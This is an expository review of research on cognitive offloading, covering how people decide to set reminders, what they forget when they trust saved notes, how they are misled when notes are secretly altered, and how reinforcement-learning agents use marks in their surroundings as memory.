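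In this version, a person asks for a hint whenever P is below a threshold C = (0.075 − β₀)/β₁. As an invented example, suppose she thinks a hint would add 0.3 to her chance of recalling a word she has no hope of recalling alone, and nothing for a word she is sure of. Then β₀ is 0.3, β₁ is −0.3 and C is 0.75, so she should ask whenever she thinks her chance of recall is below 75%. Other values of β₀ and β₁ give the same threshold, so we can infer C from her choices but not her beliefs about how much a hint would help.

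The model is Bayesian. It represents each person's chance of recall as a probability distribution centred on their score in the trials without help, and estimates their threshold from their choices. For simplicity, it also assumes that people know their own chances of recall, so it explains how confidence could lead someone to consult an external store but does not account for mistaken confidence. In later experiments, Hu and colleagues also asked for confidence ratings, which predicted who would use the saved information and for which words.

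### Paying people for their points

If people use too many reminders only because they underrate their memory, paying them for points should make no difference, because they would already be choosing whatever they believed would score highest. But if they also dislike the effort of remembering, payment should reduce the bias, because it makes each point worth more while the effort stays the same. In the extended equation, payment makes e smaller.

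Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020) ran this test in *Excessive use of reminders*. Payment reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The reduction suggests that people had been giving up points to avoid effort, and the remaining bias could be due to mistaken beliefs. This inference isn't conclusive, because payment could also lead people to think harder about which option is better. Still, it fits a common view that mental effort is unpleasant because keeping one instruction in mind leaves less room for others. A screen or a phone has room for all of them.

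Reward also affects which items people write down. Dupont and colleagues found that people were much more likely to set reminders for intentions that earned a larger reward, and that this freed their memory for the less valuable ones. This works well as long as the reminders do, but if they fail, people may remember only the less valuable intentions.

Payment may also leave some of the bias in place because people tend to avoid gambles over gains. Setting reminders gives a nearly certain result, while relying on memory is a gamble. Most people would take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. When the same amounts are losses, most prefer to gamble. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, asked whether this applies to reminders. Some of their 141 participants played the usual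 game. Others lost 10 points for each special circle they got wrong and, if they had chosen reminders, between 1 and 9 points for each one they got right. Every outcome in the second game is 10 points lower than in the first, so the best choice is the same in both.

People who were earning points used too many reminders, as in earlier experiments, while people who were losing points chose closer to the optimum. A second experiment, in which everyone played both games, gave the same result, and less confident people had a larger bias in both games. Neither beliefs about memory nor dislike of effort obviously explains why the wording should matter. Caution about risk therefore looks like a further cause, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for dislike of effort.

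### Continuing with the first method

Scarampi and Gilbert (2020) tested for habit by making some people set reminders in the first half of the circle task and making others use only their memory. In the second half everyone could choose, and people tended to continue with the method they had started with. The experimenters had chosen the first method, so this can't be because the people who started with reminders had worse memories to begin with. The people who went on memorizing coloured blocks after a delay had ended behaved similarly.

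Besides habit, another possible explanation is that people who begin with reminders get less practice at remembering. Their memory for the task might end up worse, and then setting reminders would be the right choice. Scarampi and Gilbert tested this in another experiment and found that earlier use of reminders had no effect on unaided memory, at least in the short term. But a more recent journal study, reported by Setionago (2026) in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, suggests that people who rely on reminders may miss the chance to learn to remember without them. If that effect is large, some of what looks like habit may be a reasonable response to lack of practice.

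A different task gives clearer signs of habit. In *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* (Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist, 2025), 158 students listened to sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters and then reported them. They could write the letters down as they listened. Practice was either easy, with 2, 4 or 6 letters, or difficult, with 6, 8 or 10. Difficult practice led students to write more later, and the increase was greatest for the small sets. Since hardly anyone needs paper to remember two letters, many of these students seem to have settled on writing during practice and carried on without reconsidering it each time.

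There was already a sign of this in Gilbert's first experiment, where most people set reminders either for every exception or for none, even though the number of exceptions varied from trial to trial. Sticking to one method saves the effort of deciding, so the habit may itself be a way of avoiding effort, which makes the two harder to separate in a person than in an experiment.

### Children who know they will forget

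People who expect to forget don't always set reminders. Redshaw and colleagues (2018) gave the circle task to children aged about 7 to 13, with either one or three exceptions to remember. Children of 11 and over behaved like adults and set many more reminders for three exceptions than for one. Children under 9 set about the same number for both. Yet when asked how well they would do, the younger children were, if anything, more aware than the older ones that they would forget more with three exceptions.

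Age alone doesn't explain the failure. Bulley and colleagues (2020) taught children how to set reminders and gave them a simpler test, in which something prompted them to recall each item. Even four-year-olds then set more reminders when they had more to remember. When children had to think of the method themselves, only the older ones set more reminders as the amount to remember increased. The circle task may be harder for young children because they must remember to act without a prompt and because easy and difficult trials are mixed together.

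Scarampi and Gilbert (2021) found that people aged 65 to 84 remembered less than people aged 18 to 30 but set only slightly more reminders, a difference that could be due to chance. The older group overestimated its unaided memory, while the younger group judged its own about right. This overconfidence could explain why older adults relied too little on reminders, whereas the children had accurate beliefs but did not act on them.

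### Beliefs that change without changing behaviour

Adults, too, can change their beliefs about their memory without changing their behaviour. In *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020) gave 159 students three memory tests. They then falsely told some students that they had done better than nearly 80% of their peers, and others that they had done worse than nearly 80%. A control group received no feedback. All the students then copied patterns of twelve coloured squares, and the researchers recorded how much they relied on the original rather than on memory.

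The false scores changed students' opinions of their memory in the expected directions, but not how they copied. Students given low scores still reported afterwards that they had relied more on the original. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that the experience of doing a task may matter as well as general beliefs about one's memory. Copying constantly shows a person how much she can hold in mind, and she decides every few seconds whether to look again. Someone who chooses a method for a whole trial, as in the circle-dragging task, has more reason to rely on her general opinion of her memory. This would also fit Meyerhoff and colleagues' finding that people who look often when copying aren't especially likely to set reminders.

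Chiappe and colleagues found no link between confidence and writing letters down either, although students who were more motivated to get the letters right did write more. This may be because they measured confidence by asking students how accurate they expected to be in trials where they could write. A student with a poor memory can still expect to do very well by writing everything down, so the question doesn't isolate confidence in unaided memory, which is what should matter.

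Even the link between actual memory and reminders is uncertain. A person who remembers less has a lower break-even value and should use reminders more, as Gilbert and colleagues found in 2020. With the letter task, Risko and Dunn found that people with poorer short-term memory wrote more, but Morrison and Richmond didn't find this in a much larger sample. Data from Chiappe and colleagues may partly explain the disagreement, because poorer memory went with more writing only for sets of intermediate size. Nearly everyone finds two letters easy and ten too many, so averaging over all the sets can hide a real relationship.

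### Training people to judge their memory

If mistaken beliefs cause some of the bias, correcting them should reduce it. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020) tested this with 116 people. Before each of nine practice trials, half of them predicted what percentage of special circles they would get right. Afterwards they saw their prediction next to their score and were told whether they had guessed too high or too low. The other half did the same trials without predictions or feedback.

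The training corrected people's beliefs about their memory but did not reduce their bias toward reminders. Untrained people underestimated their unaided accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average, and trained people by less than one. The trained group's reminder bias was 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the untrained group. Everyone received a flat payment of $7.50, so Engeler and Gilbert suggested that people may have used reminders to avoid effort, whatever they believed about their memory.

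Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, repeated the experiment with 164 people, a shorter task, five training trials and a £1 bonus for everyone who scored in the top half. This time the trained group had a bias of 0.8 points, half the untrained group's 1.6.

The extended equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the bias in the two experiments could come from people's beliefs about their accuracy. If people didn't mind effort and correctly judged their accuracy with reminders, their bias would be ten times the amount by which they underestimated their unaided accuracy, divided by their accuracy with reminders. The table applies this formula to each group's averages, using confidence ratings from before and after the choices.

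| Group | Underestimate of unaided accuracy (percentage points) | Bias that this would produce | Bias observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment, no training | 14.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Flat payment, training | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Bonus, no training | 12.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Bonus, training | 8.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Mistaken beliefs could account for most or all of the average bias in three of the four groups, but not in the group that received training and a flat payment. Dislike of effort might explain that group's bias, but then the untrained group with the same flat payment should have had a bias of about 3 points, from beliefs and effort together. Perhaps the trained people had learned what number to report when asked about their accuracy but didn't use that number when choosing. We can't tell from averages which explanation is right, and the two experiments differed in more than the payment.

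In a second experiment, Ngai and Gilbert divided 416 people into four groups to find out which part of the training works. One group only practised. Another practised and made predictions, a third also saw its scores, and the fourth was also told whether it had guessed too high or too low.

| Group | Average bias | Average distance from break-even, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0.8 | 2.4 |
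| Predictions | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Predictions and scores | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Predictions, scores and "too high" or "too low" | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The average bias didn't fall reliably, and it was highest in the group with the full training. The distance from break-even did shrink, mainly when people saw their scores. The two measures can change differently because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average bias but not in the distance. If one person switches 2 points too low and another 2 points too high, their average bias is zero both before and after training that corrects them. Ngai and Gilbert conclude that the training helped underconfident people trust their memory more and overconfident people trust it less.

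This result is more useful than a general fall in reminders would have been, but the evidence for it is modest. Ngai and Gilbert had planned to use the average bias as their main measure and hadn't preregistered the analysis of distances. The effect was small, and the overall difference among the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Even with the full training, people switched about 2 points away from their break-even value. Some of that distance must be measurement error, because the researchers estimated each person's switching value from only 16 choices.

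## Notes taken away without warning: the effect of expected reliability

People who set reminders in the circle task could count on finding them, but in everyday life phones run out of battery and people leave lists on the kitchen table. How much people remember without their notes may depend on how reliable they expected the notes to be when they wrote them. Psychologists have studied this mainly with the withdrawal test.

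### Expecting a list and not getting it

*Offloading memory* (Kelly and Risko, 2019) describes an experiment in which students heard 20 words, one every four seconds, and wrote each one down. They put the list in a folder, waited about 13 seconds and typed all the words they could. In the first three rounds they could open the folder and copy from the list, and they got nearly everything right. In the fourth round nobody could open it. Half of the students learned this before hearing the words, and the other half only after writing them all down.

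The first three rounds gave students a reason to trust the list. In the fourth, both groups wrote down the words and took the test without the list, so they differed only in what they expected while listening and in whether losing the list surprised them. Kelly and Risko ran the experiment twice, with 64 students each time. Students who expected to have the list recalled 36% of the words in the first run and 35% in the second, compared with 49% and 51% for those who knew they wouldn't have it.

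Most of the loss came at the beginning of the list. People usually remember the first few words well, probably because they keep repeating them to themselves as later words arrive. Students who knew they would have no list recalled the first word 77% of the time and the second 73%, while those who expected the list recalled them 42% and 34% of the time. The students who expected the list did no worse on the last two words, which would still have been fresh without repetition. When Kelly and Risko combined the two experiments, these students recalled more of the last two words than the others did (68% compared with 54%). This pattern suggests that people who trust a list stop rehearsing, much as they do when an experimenter tells them to forget a word. A later experiment in *On the effects of offloading memory on memory performance* (Kelly, 2020) suggests that the effect on the early words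 may be smaller than these figures indicate.

Kelly and Risko (2022) measured effort more directly in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability* by letting people study at their own pace. In two online experiments, 90 and 110 participants typed each word and moved on when they were ready.

| In the fourth round | Expected the list | Knew they would have no list |
|---|---|---|
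| Change in study time per word since the third round (seconds) | −0.01 and −0.11 | +0.76 and +0.53 |
| Reported using a memory strategy, such as making up a sentence | 40% and 27% | 82% and 55% |
| Words recalled | 24% and 26% | 47% and 43% |

People who knew they would have no list studied for longer and tried harder to remember. Kelly and Risko estimated how much of the difference in recall this extra effort could explain. Longer study accounted for 21% of it in one experiment and 27% in the other, and strategy use for 45% and 37%. These shares overlap, so we can't add them together, and they may understate the role of effort. Everyone had to type each word, which set a minimum on study time, and people reported their strategies only after the recall test, when they had some idea of how well they had done.

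But effort may not be the only cause. Kelly and Risko suggest that alarm at finding the list gone could make the words harder to recall. Another of their experiments also points to a cause besides effort (Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues, 2025, *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*). People who expected to see the beginnings of the words, but then saw nothing, recalled fewer words than people who had expected no help, even though the two groups didn't seem to differ in how hard they had studied.

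### Saved files and new learning

If people stop maintaining saved material in memory, they should have more capacity for something else. Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, ask whether saving digital material helps people remember what they encounter next. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, summarize three experiments on this question that Storm and Stone published in 2015. People studied a list of words in a computer file, then a second list. When they believed the first file was saved and would be available for the test, they remembered more of the second list, which they hadn't saved. Storm and Stone attribute this to less interference from the words in the saved file.

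The benefit was for a list that people had never expected to have at the test, so surprise can't easily explain it. When people had experienced the saving process failing, saving the first list no longer helped them with the second. Presumably they kept the first list in mind as a precaution, although the second list's scores are only indirect evidence of this.

In the best-known experiment on saved information, by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), people typed facts into a computer. The experimenters told half of them that the computer would save the facts and the other half that it would erase them. Nobody could use the file during the test, and those who thought the computer had erased their facts recalled more. Eskritt and Ma (2014) found something similar with paper notes. When tested without their notes, people who had been able to take them while studying an array of pictures remembered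 the pictures' locations less well than people who hadn't.

The word-list experiments support the same conclusion with different materials, and Kelly and colleagues describe the effect on free recall as often large or very large. But these are not direct replications of the computer experiment. In the same 2011 paper, Sparrow and colleagues also reported that difficult trivia questions make people think of computers, but Camerer and colleagues (2018) couldn't reproduce that result when they repeated 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science. The trivia experiment didn't involve saving anything, so the failure to reproduce it is weak evidence about whether people remember less of what they expect to find in a file.

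### What people forget when they trust a list

How much trusting a list impairs memory depends on the type of memory test. Kelly and colleagues ran five experiments in which people had to recognize the words they had studied among new ones, instead of recalling them unaided. People who had expected to have the list did only slightly worse. The impairment was in recollection, meaning memory of having studied the word, rather than in the feeling that it is familiar. Seeing a word helps people remember it, so a person who hasn't rehearsed it can still recognize it. Participants didn't predict that losing the list would hurt their performance on a recognition test, although people in earlier experiments had predicted that it would hurt free recall.

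Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, tested whether people who lose a list still remember what kinds of items were on it, as a shopper might remember that she needed some fruit and something from the dairy counter. They gave people 48 words in random order, six from each of eight categories, and ran the experiment twice with 40 people each time. As in Kelly and Risko's experiments, everyone saved the words and then lost access to them, but only half knew in advance that this would happen.

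People who expected the list recalled words from fewer categories, and fewer words from each category they did remember. They were also less likely to recall words from the same category together, which suggests that they used the categories less to search their memory. In a recognition test afterwards, they correctly identified 68% of the studied words in both experiments, compared with 85% and 86% for the other group. They also wrongly accepted about 20% of the new words, compared with about 10%. These differences are larger than those Kelly and colleagues found, possibly because Magen and Tomer-Offen gave the recall test first. Recalling a word can make it easier to recognize later, and the group that recalled more words would have had more of this practice.

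Earlier experiments had suggested that people keep the gist of what they save. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, used lists of words related to a theme. After studying words such as "bed", "pillow" and "night", people often wrongly recall "sleep". Lu and colleagues found more false recall when people had offloaded the list, whereas Magen and Tomer-Offen describe the rate as similar in the two groups. In either case, people who trusted the list had kept its theme. Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest that this is because the earlier lists had only 10 to 15 words and a single theme, which is hard to miss. Their own list, which may be more like a real shopping list, required people to notice eight categories among 48 jumbled words.

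### Reminders with certain and even odds

In all these experiments, people either expected to have their notes or knew that they wouldn't. Outside experiments, people are often less sure either way, and Dupre and Ball tested an intermediate case. Their 2026 study used a prospective memory task, in which people had to remember to do something later. The 320 students in the analysis judged whether strings of letters were real words, while also watching for certain words and responding to them. If "DUNE" appeared, for instance, they had to press the space bar and type "MANOR", the word they had learned with it.

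In each of the two sessions, students were first given four such pairs to learn. They then made 201 word judgments in which none of the four target words appeared. Four times during this delay, the computer prompted them to report whether they were thinking about the word judgments, the pairs or something else. They then made another 162 judgments, in which all four targets appeared.

In the first session, two of the three groups expected and received reminders, which were the word pairs displayed in yellow at the top of the screen. Before the second session, Dupre and Ball told one of these groups that reminders were certain to appear and the other that the chance was 50%. The third group heard nothing about reminders in either session. The researchers ran the procedure as two experiments. In one, both groups that had been told about reminders received them in the second session, and in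 the other neither did.

| What students heard before the second session | Share of thoughts about the pairs, first session | Share of thoughts about the pairs, second session | Accuracy in the second session when reminders appeared | Accuracy in the second session when no reminders appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders certain | 0.26 and 0.18 | 0.16 and 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Reminders 50% likely | 0.21 and 0.23 | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
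| Nothing about reminders | 0.28 and 0.29 | 0.45 and 0.36 | 0.24 (no reminders) | 0.29 |

*Where a cell has two figures, the first is from the experiment in which reminders appeared in the second session and the second is from the one in which they didn't.*

In the follow-up tests, only the difference between 0.15 and 0.29 was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = .045). The tests therefore don't establish the apparent pattern in the last column, that the more people trusted the reminders, the worse they did without them. Dupre and Ball also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is a real difference with how probable they are if there isn't. It was 2.78 for this comparison, and they treat values between 1 and 3 as equivocal.

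The students with even odds didn't differ reliably from either of the other groups. The Bayes factor for the comparison with the group promised certainty was 0.31, so the data were about three times as probable if the two groups did equally well than if they differed. We therefore can't say that even odds protected students from the harm of losing their reminders, or that even odds made them do worse.

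The test also made a loss hard to detect. There were only four targets, and students with no reminders responded correctly to about 1.2 of them on average (an accuracy of 0.29), which left the other groups little room to do worse. Students who had been promised that reminders were certain responded correctly to about 0.6.

The students' reported thoughts are much stronger evidence, the best in the study, that people offload substitutively when they are certain of a reminder. During the delay in the second session, students who were certain of reminders thought about the pairs less than students who expected none (Bayes factor above 1,000) and less than those with even odds (110). They thought more about the word judgments instead. How often their minds wandered to something else did not reliably differ. Surprise at losing the reminders can't explain the difference, because the computer asked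 about their thoughts before any reminders were due. It remains unclear whether even odds reduced thoughts about the pairs compared with no reminders (Bayes factor 0.88).

### Whether trust has to be learned

By contrast, in an earlier study by Dupre and Ball's group (Dupre, Peper and Ball, 2024), people who were told that their reminders would be perfectly reliable thought about what they had to do just as often as people without reminders. That study had only one block with reminders, so people couldn't learn from experience that the reminders worked. In the first session of the 2026 study, thoughts about the pairs again didn't differ reliably between groups. The difference appeared only in the second session, after the reminders had worked once.

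Dupre and Ball conclude that people learned to trust the reminders. This is plausible, but people seem to have needed a promise of certainty as well as experience. The students with even odds had also seen the reminders work in the first session, yet in the second session they still thought about the pairs about twice as often as those who were promised certainty.

Experience may also have changed the group without reminders. Its share of thoughts about the pairs rose from 0.28 to 0.45 in one experiment and from 0.29 to 0.36 in the other. In the group that was certain of reminders, the share fell from 0.26 to 0.16 and from 0.18 to 0.13. Across the two experiments, the rise among students without reminders accounted for more than half of the widening gap. These students had responded correctly to only about 30% of the targets in the first session, and may have realized that they needed to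 try harder. Testing a group whose reminders failed in the first session, but who were then promised that reminders would be certain, would help show how much of the effect depends on success with reminders in particular.

Other experiments show that people can lose trust without any bad experience. Kelly and Risko's participants had used their lists successfully for three rounds, but studied longer once they learned that the next list would be unavailable. Pereira and colleagues describe an experiment by Weis and Wiese (2019) in which people could rotate a picture in their heads or with a knob. They used the knob less when it became less reliable, and also when the experimenters led them to believe it was less reliable than it was.

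It may be easier to persuade people to distrust a store than to trust one, although Sparrow and colleagues' participants remembered less after only being told that the computer would save their facts. Perhaps intentions differ from facts because people tend to keep thinking about things they have yet to do. Landsiedel and Gilbert (2015) found that reminders reduced activity in brain regions involved in recalling what an intention was, but not in regions associated with thinking about the future. A person might quickly stop rehearsing the word "MANOR" and still keep in mind that she had something to do.

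### Words added in secret

Someone who stops rehearsing what she wrote remembers less to check her notes against if another person changes them. Risko and colleagues had students type lists of words into a file and then write the words on paper with the file open. After three ordinary rounds, a researcher secretly added a word to the fourth list while the student counted backwards for 30 seconds.

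In the first experiment, all 72 students copied down the added word, but 19 of them then gave a confidence of 0% that they had heard it. For 17 of those 19, the word was at the top of their list. Some may have thought they were supposed to copy whatever was in the file. Counting everyone who wrote the word would therefore overestimate how many had been fooled.

When the researchers added a word to the middle of the list, students' average confidence in it was 79%, compared with 89% for words they had actually heard. When the added word was at the top, average confidence in it was 46%. When asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 86% of the middle group and 56% of the top group showed no knowledge of the change. The researchers then told everyone that they might have added a word. With the list in front of them, only 28% of the middle group and 53% of the top group could pick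 it out, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

Some students later remembered the added word as one they had heard. In a second experiment, Risko and colleagues gave 40 students a surprise test after the task. The students had to decide, without the file, which words had been on the final list. They accepted the added word 60% of the time, words they had heard 66% of the time, and new words 2.5% of the time. In a third experiment, with 120 students, they accepted the added word 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 70% for words they had heard and 4% for new ones.

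Pereira and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. In their first two experiments, they secretly added a word to each participant's list in the fourth round, told the participants about it, and then added another in the fifth. In their third experiment, they told half of the participants before the fourth list that they wouldn't have it at the test, but then gave everyone the list with a word added.

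| Who took part | Accepted the added word without a warning | Accepted the added word with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 32 students, before and after learning of the tampering | 94% | 72% |
| 80 people online, before and after learning of the tampering | 78% | 41% |
| 160 people online, half of them told to expect no list | 66% | 44% |

The second experiment also included 80 people who never learned of the tampering. Their acceptance of the added word fell only from 65% to 58%, so most of the improvement in the warned group was probably due to the warning. Warned people accepted genuine words about as often as before, which suggests that they got better at telling genuine words from added ones instead of becoming suspicious of the whole list. But they reported relying on the list no less than unwarned people did, and about two in five still accepted the added word.

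The warning in the third experiment told people they would have no list, but didn't mention tampering. People who received it were still better at picking out the added word when asked (75% succeeded, compared with 54% of the others). Pereira and colleagues suggest that these people had studied the real words harder, which made the added word seem less familiar by comparison. But they also note that people may have become suspicious when the list appeared after all.

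## Reinforcement-learning agents that navigate by marks in their surroundings

The people in these experiments could always use their own memories. A researcher can build an artificial agent that has no such memory and see whether it learns to keep information in its surroundings instead. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is often zero. Training gradually makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and a memoryless policy uses only the current observation. The weights of an agent with a memoryless policy still hold what it has learned over many attempts, but nothing inside it records what has happened during the present attempt.

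### Remembering a cue or following a wall

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two agents in a T-shaped maze. A grass tile at the start meant the reward was at the left end of the crossbar, and a sand tile meant it was at the right. The agents could see only one tile around themselves, so the cue was out of sight by the time they had to turn. One agent had an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from one step to the next, and the other had no internal memory.

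Both agents nearly always reached the reward. The corridor was wide, and soon after seeing the cue, both moved to the side where the reward lay. The memoryless agent could then keep to the nearest wall, so its position served as external memory. To find out what the agents relied on, the researchers pushed each one to the opposite wall after three steps and let it continue.

| Share of runs that ended at the reward | Agent with an LSTM | Memoryless agent |
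|---|---|---|
| No push, grass cue | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| No push, sand cue | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Push to the opposite wall, grass cue | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Push to the opposite wall, sand cue | 99.6% | 0.4% |

This is a corruption test, because the push changed the information that the agent's position held. The push misled the memoryless agent, which followed the wrong wall almost as reliably as it had followed the right one. It did far worse than the 50% it would have got by guessing. Someone who only watched the two agents solve the maze would have seen no difference between them. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers often misjudge what agents remember because the field has no agreed way to test it.

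The researchers already knew that the memoryless agent could not store the cue internally, so its result mainly shows that the test works. The other agent's result is more informative because that agent could have used either its position or its LSTM, and it relied on its LSTM when the two conflicted.

An agent can also use its position as a clock. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) showed agents two flashes on a screen, between about 0.2 and 1.7 seconds apart. The agent then had to wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target, and it earned a reward only if its timing was close enough. An agent with an LSTM did this almost perfectly. It held its gaze nearly still between the flashes while activity in its internal units rose, then fell back after the second flash.

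A memoryless agent also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, its gaze moved along a fixed route, and after the second it switched to another route that ended at the target. The distance its gaze had moved indicated how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, biologists' term for how termites and other animals coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings.

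In both experiments, the agents with internal memory used it, and those without it kept the information in their position. Using internal memory carried a penalty for the program that Gray and colleagues trained to copy blocks, but not for these agents, so we can't tell whether a penalty would have made them rely more on their surroundings.

### A folded page and a shorter history

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, try to define exactly when a mark in the world can stand in for memory. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain that she saw it unfolded at some earlier time. They call the folded page an artifact of the unfolded one. In general, an observation o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if seeing o at time t guarantees that the agent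 saw o′ at an earlier time t′:

P(O_{t′} = o′ | O_t = o) = 1.

Their main theoretical result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns an agent's history, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. If a history H has m observations (with m greater than 1) and includes an artifact, then one can delete an observation and get a history H′, with m − 1 observations, that predicts the next observation just as well:

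I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. Suppose that the deleted observation occurred k steps ago. A standard rule of information theory divides the information in the full history into two parts:

I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′) + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t−k} | H′).

The last term is what the deleted observation adds for someone who already knows the rest. It is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and guarantees that the deleted observation occurred. Alice can forget that the page was once unfolded because the fold implies it. If the history contains artifacts of several different observations, she can drop all of those observations.

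The proof assumes that the artifact determines both what the earlier observation was and when it occurred. An ordinary folded page doesn't meet this assumption, because it doesn't show how long ago someone folded it. The theorem also covers only what a perfect predictor could forget without predicting less accurately, so Martin and colleagues ran experiments to test whether an agent that learns by trial and error would benefit.

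### Counting memory in weights

Martin and colleagues measure externalized memory by the extra capacity an agent needs without the marks, where capacity is the number of weights the agent can adjust as it learns. Suppose an agent with capacity C reaches a certain level of performance when it can see the marks, and an agent of the same design needs a larger capacity C′ to do as well without them. They take the difference, C′ − C, as an upper limit on the memory the first agent externalized. This is a removal test, because the agents without marks learn without them from the start.

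The agents moved around a grid of 13 by 13 cells, looking for a goal they couldn't see. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and nothing otherwise, so an agent's total reward was the number of times it reached the goal. After each arrival, it went back to the same starting cell. Every cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. An agent could see at most the nine cells around it, as an image of 24 by 24 pixels. In some settings, the image also showed a path or other marks. Agents received no reward for following a path.

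The simplest agents were linear. They estimated the value of each action by multiplying every pixel they saw by a weight and adding up the results. The table gives their average number of arrivals over 30 runs, each with different random starting weights.

| Marks visible in the grid | 16 weights per action | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
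| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer than the shortest | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path, which heads for the goal and then veers off | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks, such as circles and squares | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Fading trail left by the agent itself | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

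An agent that could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often with only 16 weights per action as an agent with 64 weights and no path. A linear agent without a path would need at least 169 weights to give each of the 169 cells its own value, whereas a few horizontal and vertical pixels of a visible path are enough to indicate a good move.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the 16-weight agent externalized at most 48 weights per action (64 − 16). That limit looks too low. The 64-weight agent without a path fell far short of the 16-weight agent's average of 6,467 arrivals with a path, while the 256-weight agent without a path slightly exceeded it. On these averages, an agent without a path would need between 64 and 256 weights to match that performance, which is 48 to 240 more than the 16-weight agent had.

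It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to memory. A linear agent has one weight per pixel for each action, so the smaller agents also saw less. The one with 16 weights saw only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the middle of its own cell, and the one with 576 saw all nine cells. The path may have made up for the smaller agents' narrow view as much as for their shortage of weights.

Martin and colleagues also tested small neural networks, which all saw the full image, so these comparisons avoid that problem. A network with two layers of 16 units arrived 4,191 times on average with the shortest path visible and 3,734 times without it. A larger network, with three such layers, arrived 3,658 times without the path. The path still helped, but much less than it helped the smallest linear agents.

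Another limit is that the researchers didn't take the path away from agents that had learned with it. Doing so could have shown how much those agents had also learned about the grid itself.

### Signposts and trails

The experimenters drew most of these marks, so those marks didn't record anything the agent had done. A visitor can follow signposts through a town without learning the streets, but we wouldn't normally say she had stored her memory on the signposts.

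In a talk with the same title, Martin (2026) sets out the assumptions behind calling this memory. One is that achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, so if the agent uses less, the environment must have supplied the rest. But marks can also change the task, as a shopping list turns recall into recognition, and the easier task may need less capacity. In that case the environment hasn't supplied the missing memory, because the task no longer requires it.

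Martin and colleagues use the random path and the landmarks to argue that their agents weren't merely following lines to the goal. Agents with 256 weights and a random path reached the goal more often than agents with 400 or 576 weights and no path. The misleading path also helped all the linear agents, so they must have learned when to ignore it or used it in some other way. They probably used these marks to tell similar cells apart. These results answer the objection that the agents followed whatever line they saw, but the marks still aren't a memory, since a landmark has even less to do with the agent's past than a signpost does. With only 16 weights, agents benefited greatly from the shortest path and hardly at all from anything else.

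The definition of an artifact doesn't settle the matter either. Every attempt begins in the same cell, so any other view the agent can recognize guarantees that it saw the starting cell earlier. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts the faint patterns in the grid without a path as artifacts, although that grid was supposed to have none.

Martin and colleagues argue that their marks satisfy criteria for external memory that draw on the philosopher Kourken Michaelian. These criteria require a memory to be useful, open to change, and selected for its relevance. They concede that a fixed path can't change, and suggest that the criteria may need refining. Michaelian himself, however, concludes in *Is external memory memory?* (2012) that even psychologically realistic criteria for external memory fail to capture the function of memory.

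The fading trail is the best test because it records what the agent has done. As the agent moved, some pixels along its route lit up, and the program erased pixels at random. The paper's settings imply that a lit pixel would last about 144 steps on average, long enough for an efficient agent to make several trips to the goal.

The evidence is much weaker for the trail than for the drawn path. Martin and colleagues found a statistically significant effect at 256 weights, where the agent with a trail arrived 7,599 times, compared with 6,434 for the 400-weight agent without one. But that larger agent had done worse than the 256-weight agent without a trail (6,842), even though extra weights should help. Between the two 256-weight agents, the trail's advantage is only about 1.4 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. At 400 weights, the researchers report weaker evidence, at the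 0.11 level, but the agent with a trail averaged 7,639 arrivals, slightly fewer than the 7,784 for the 576-weight agent without one. In his talk, Martin says that with the trail, the definition is only approximately satisfied in a few cases.

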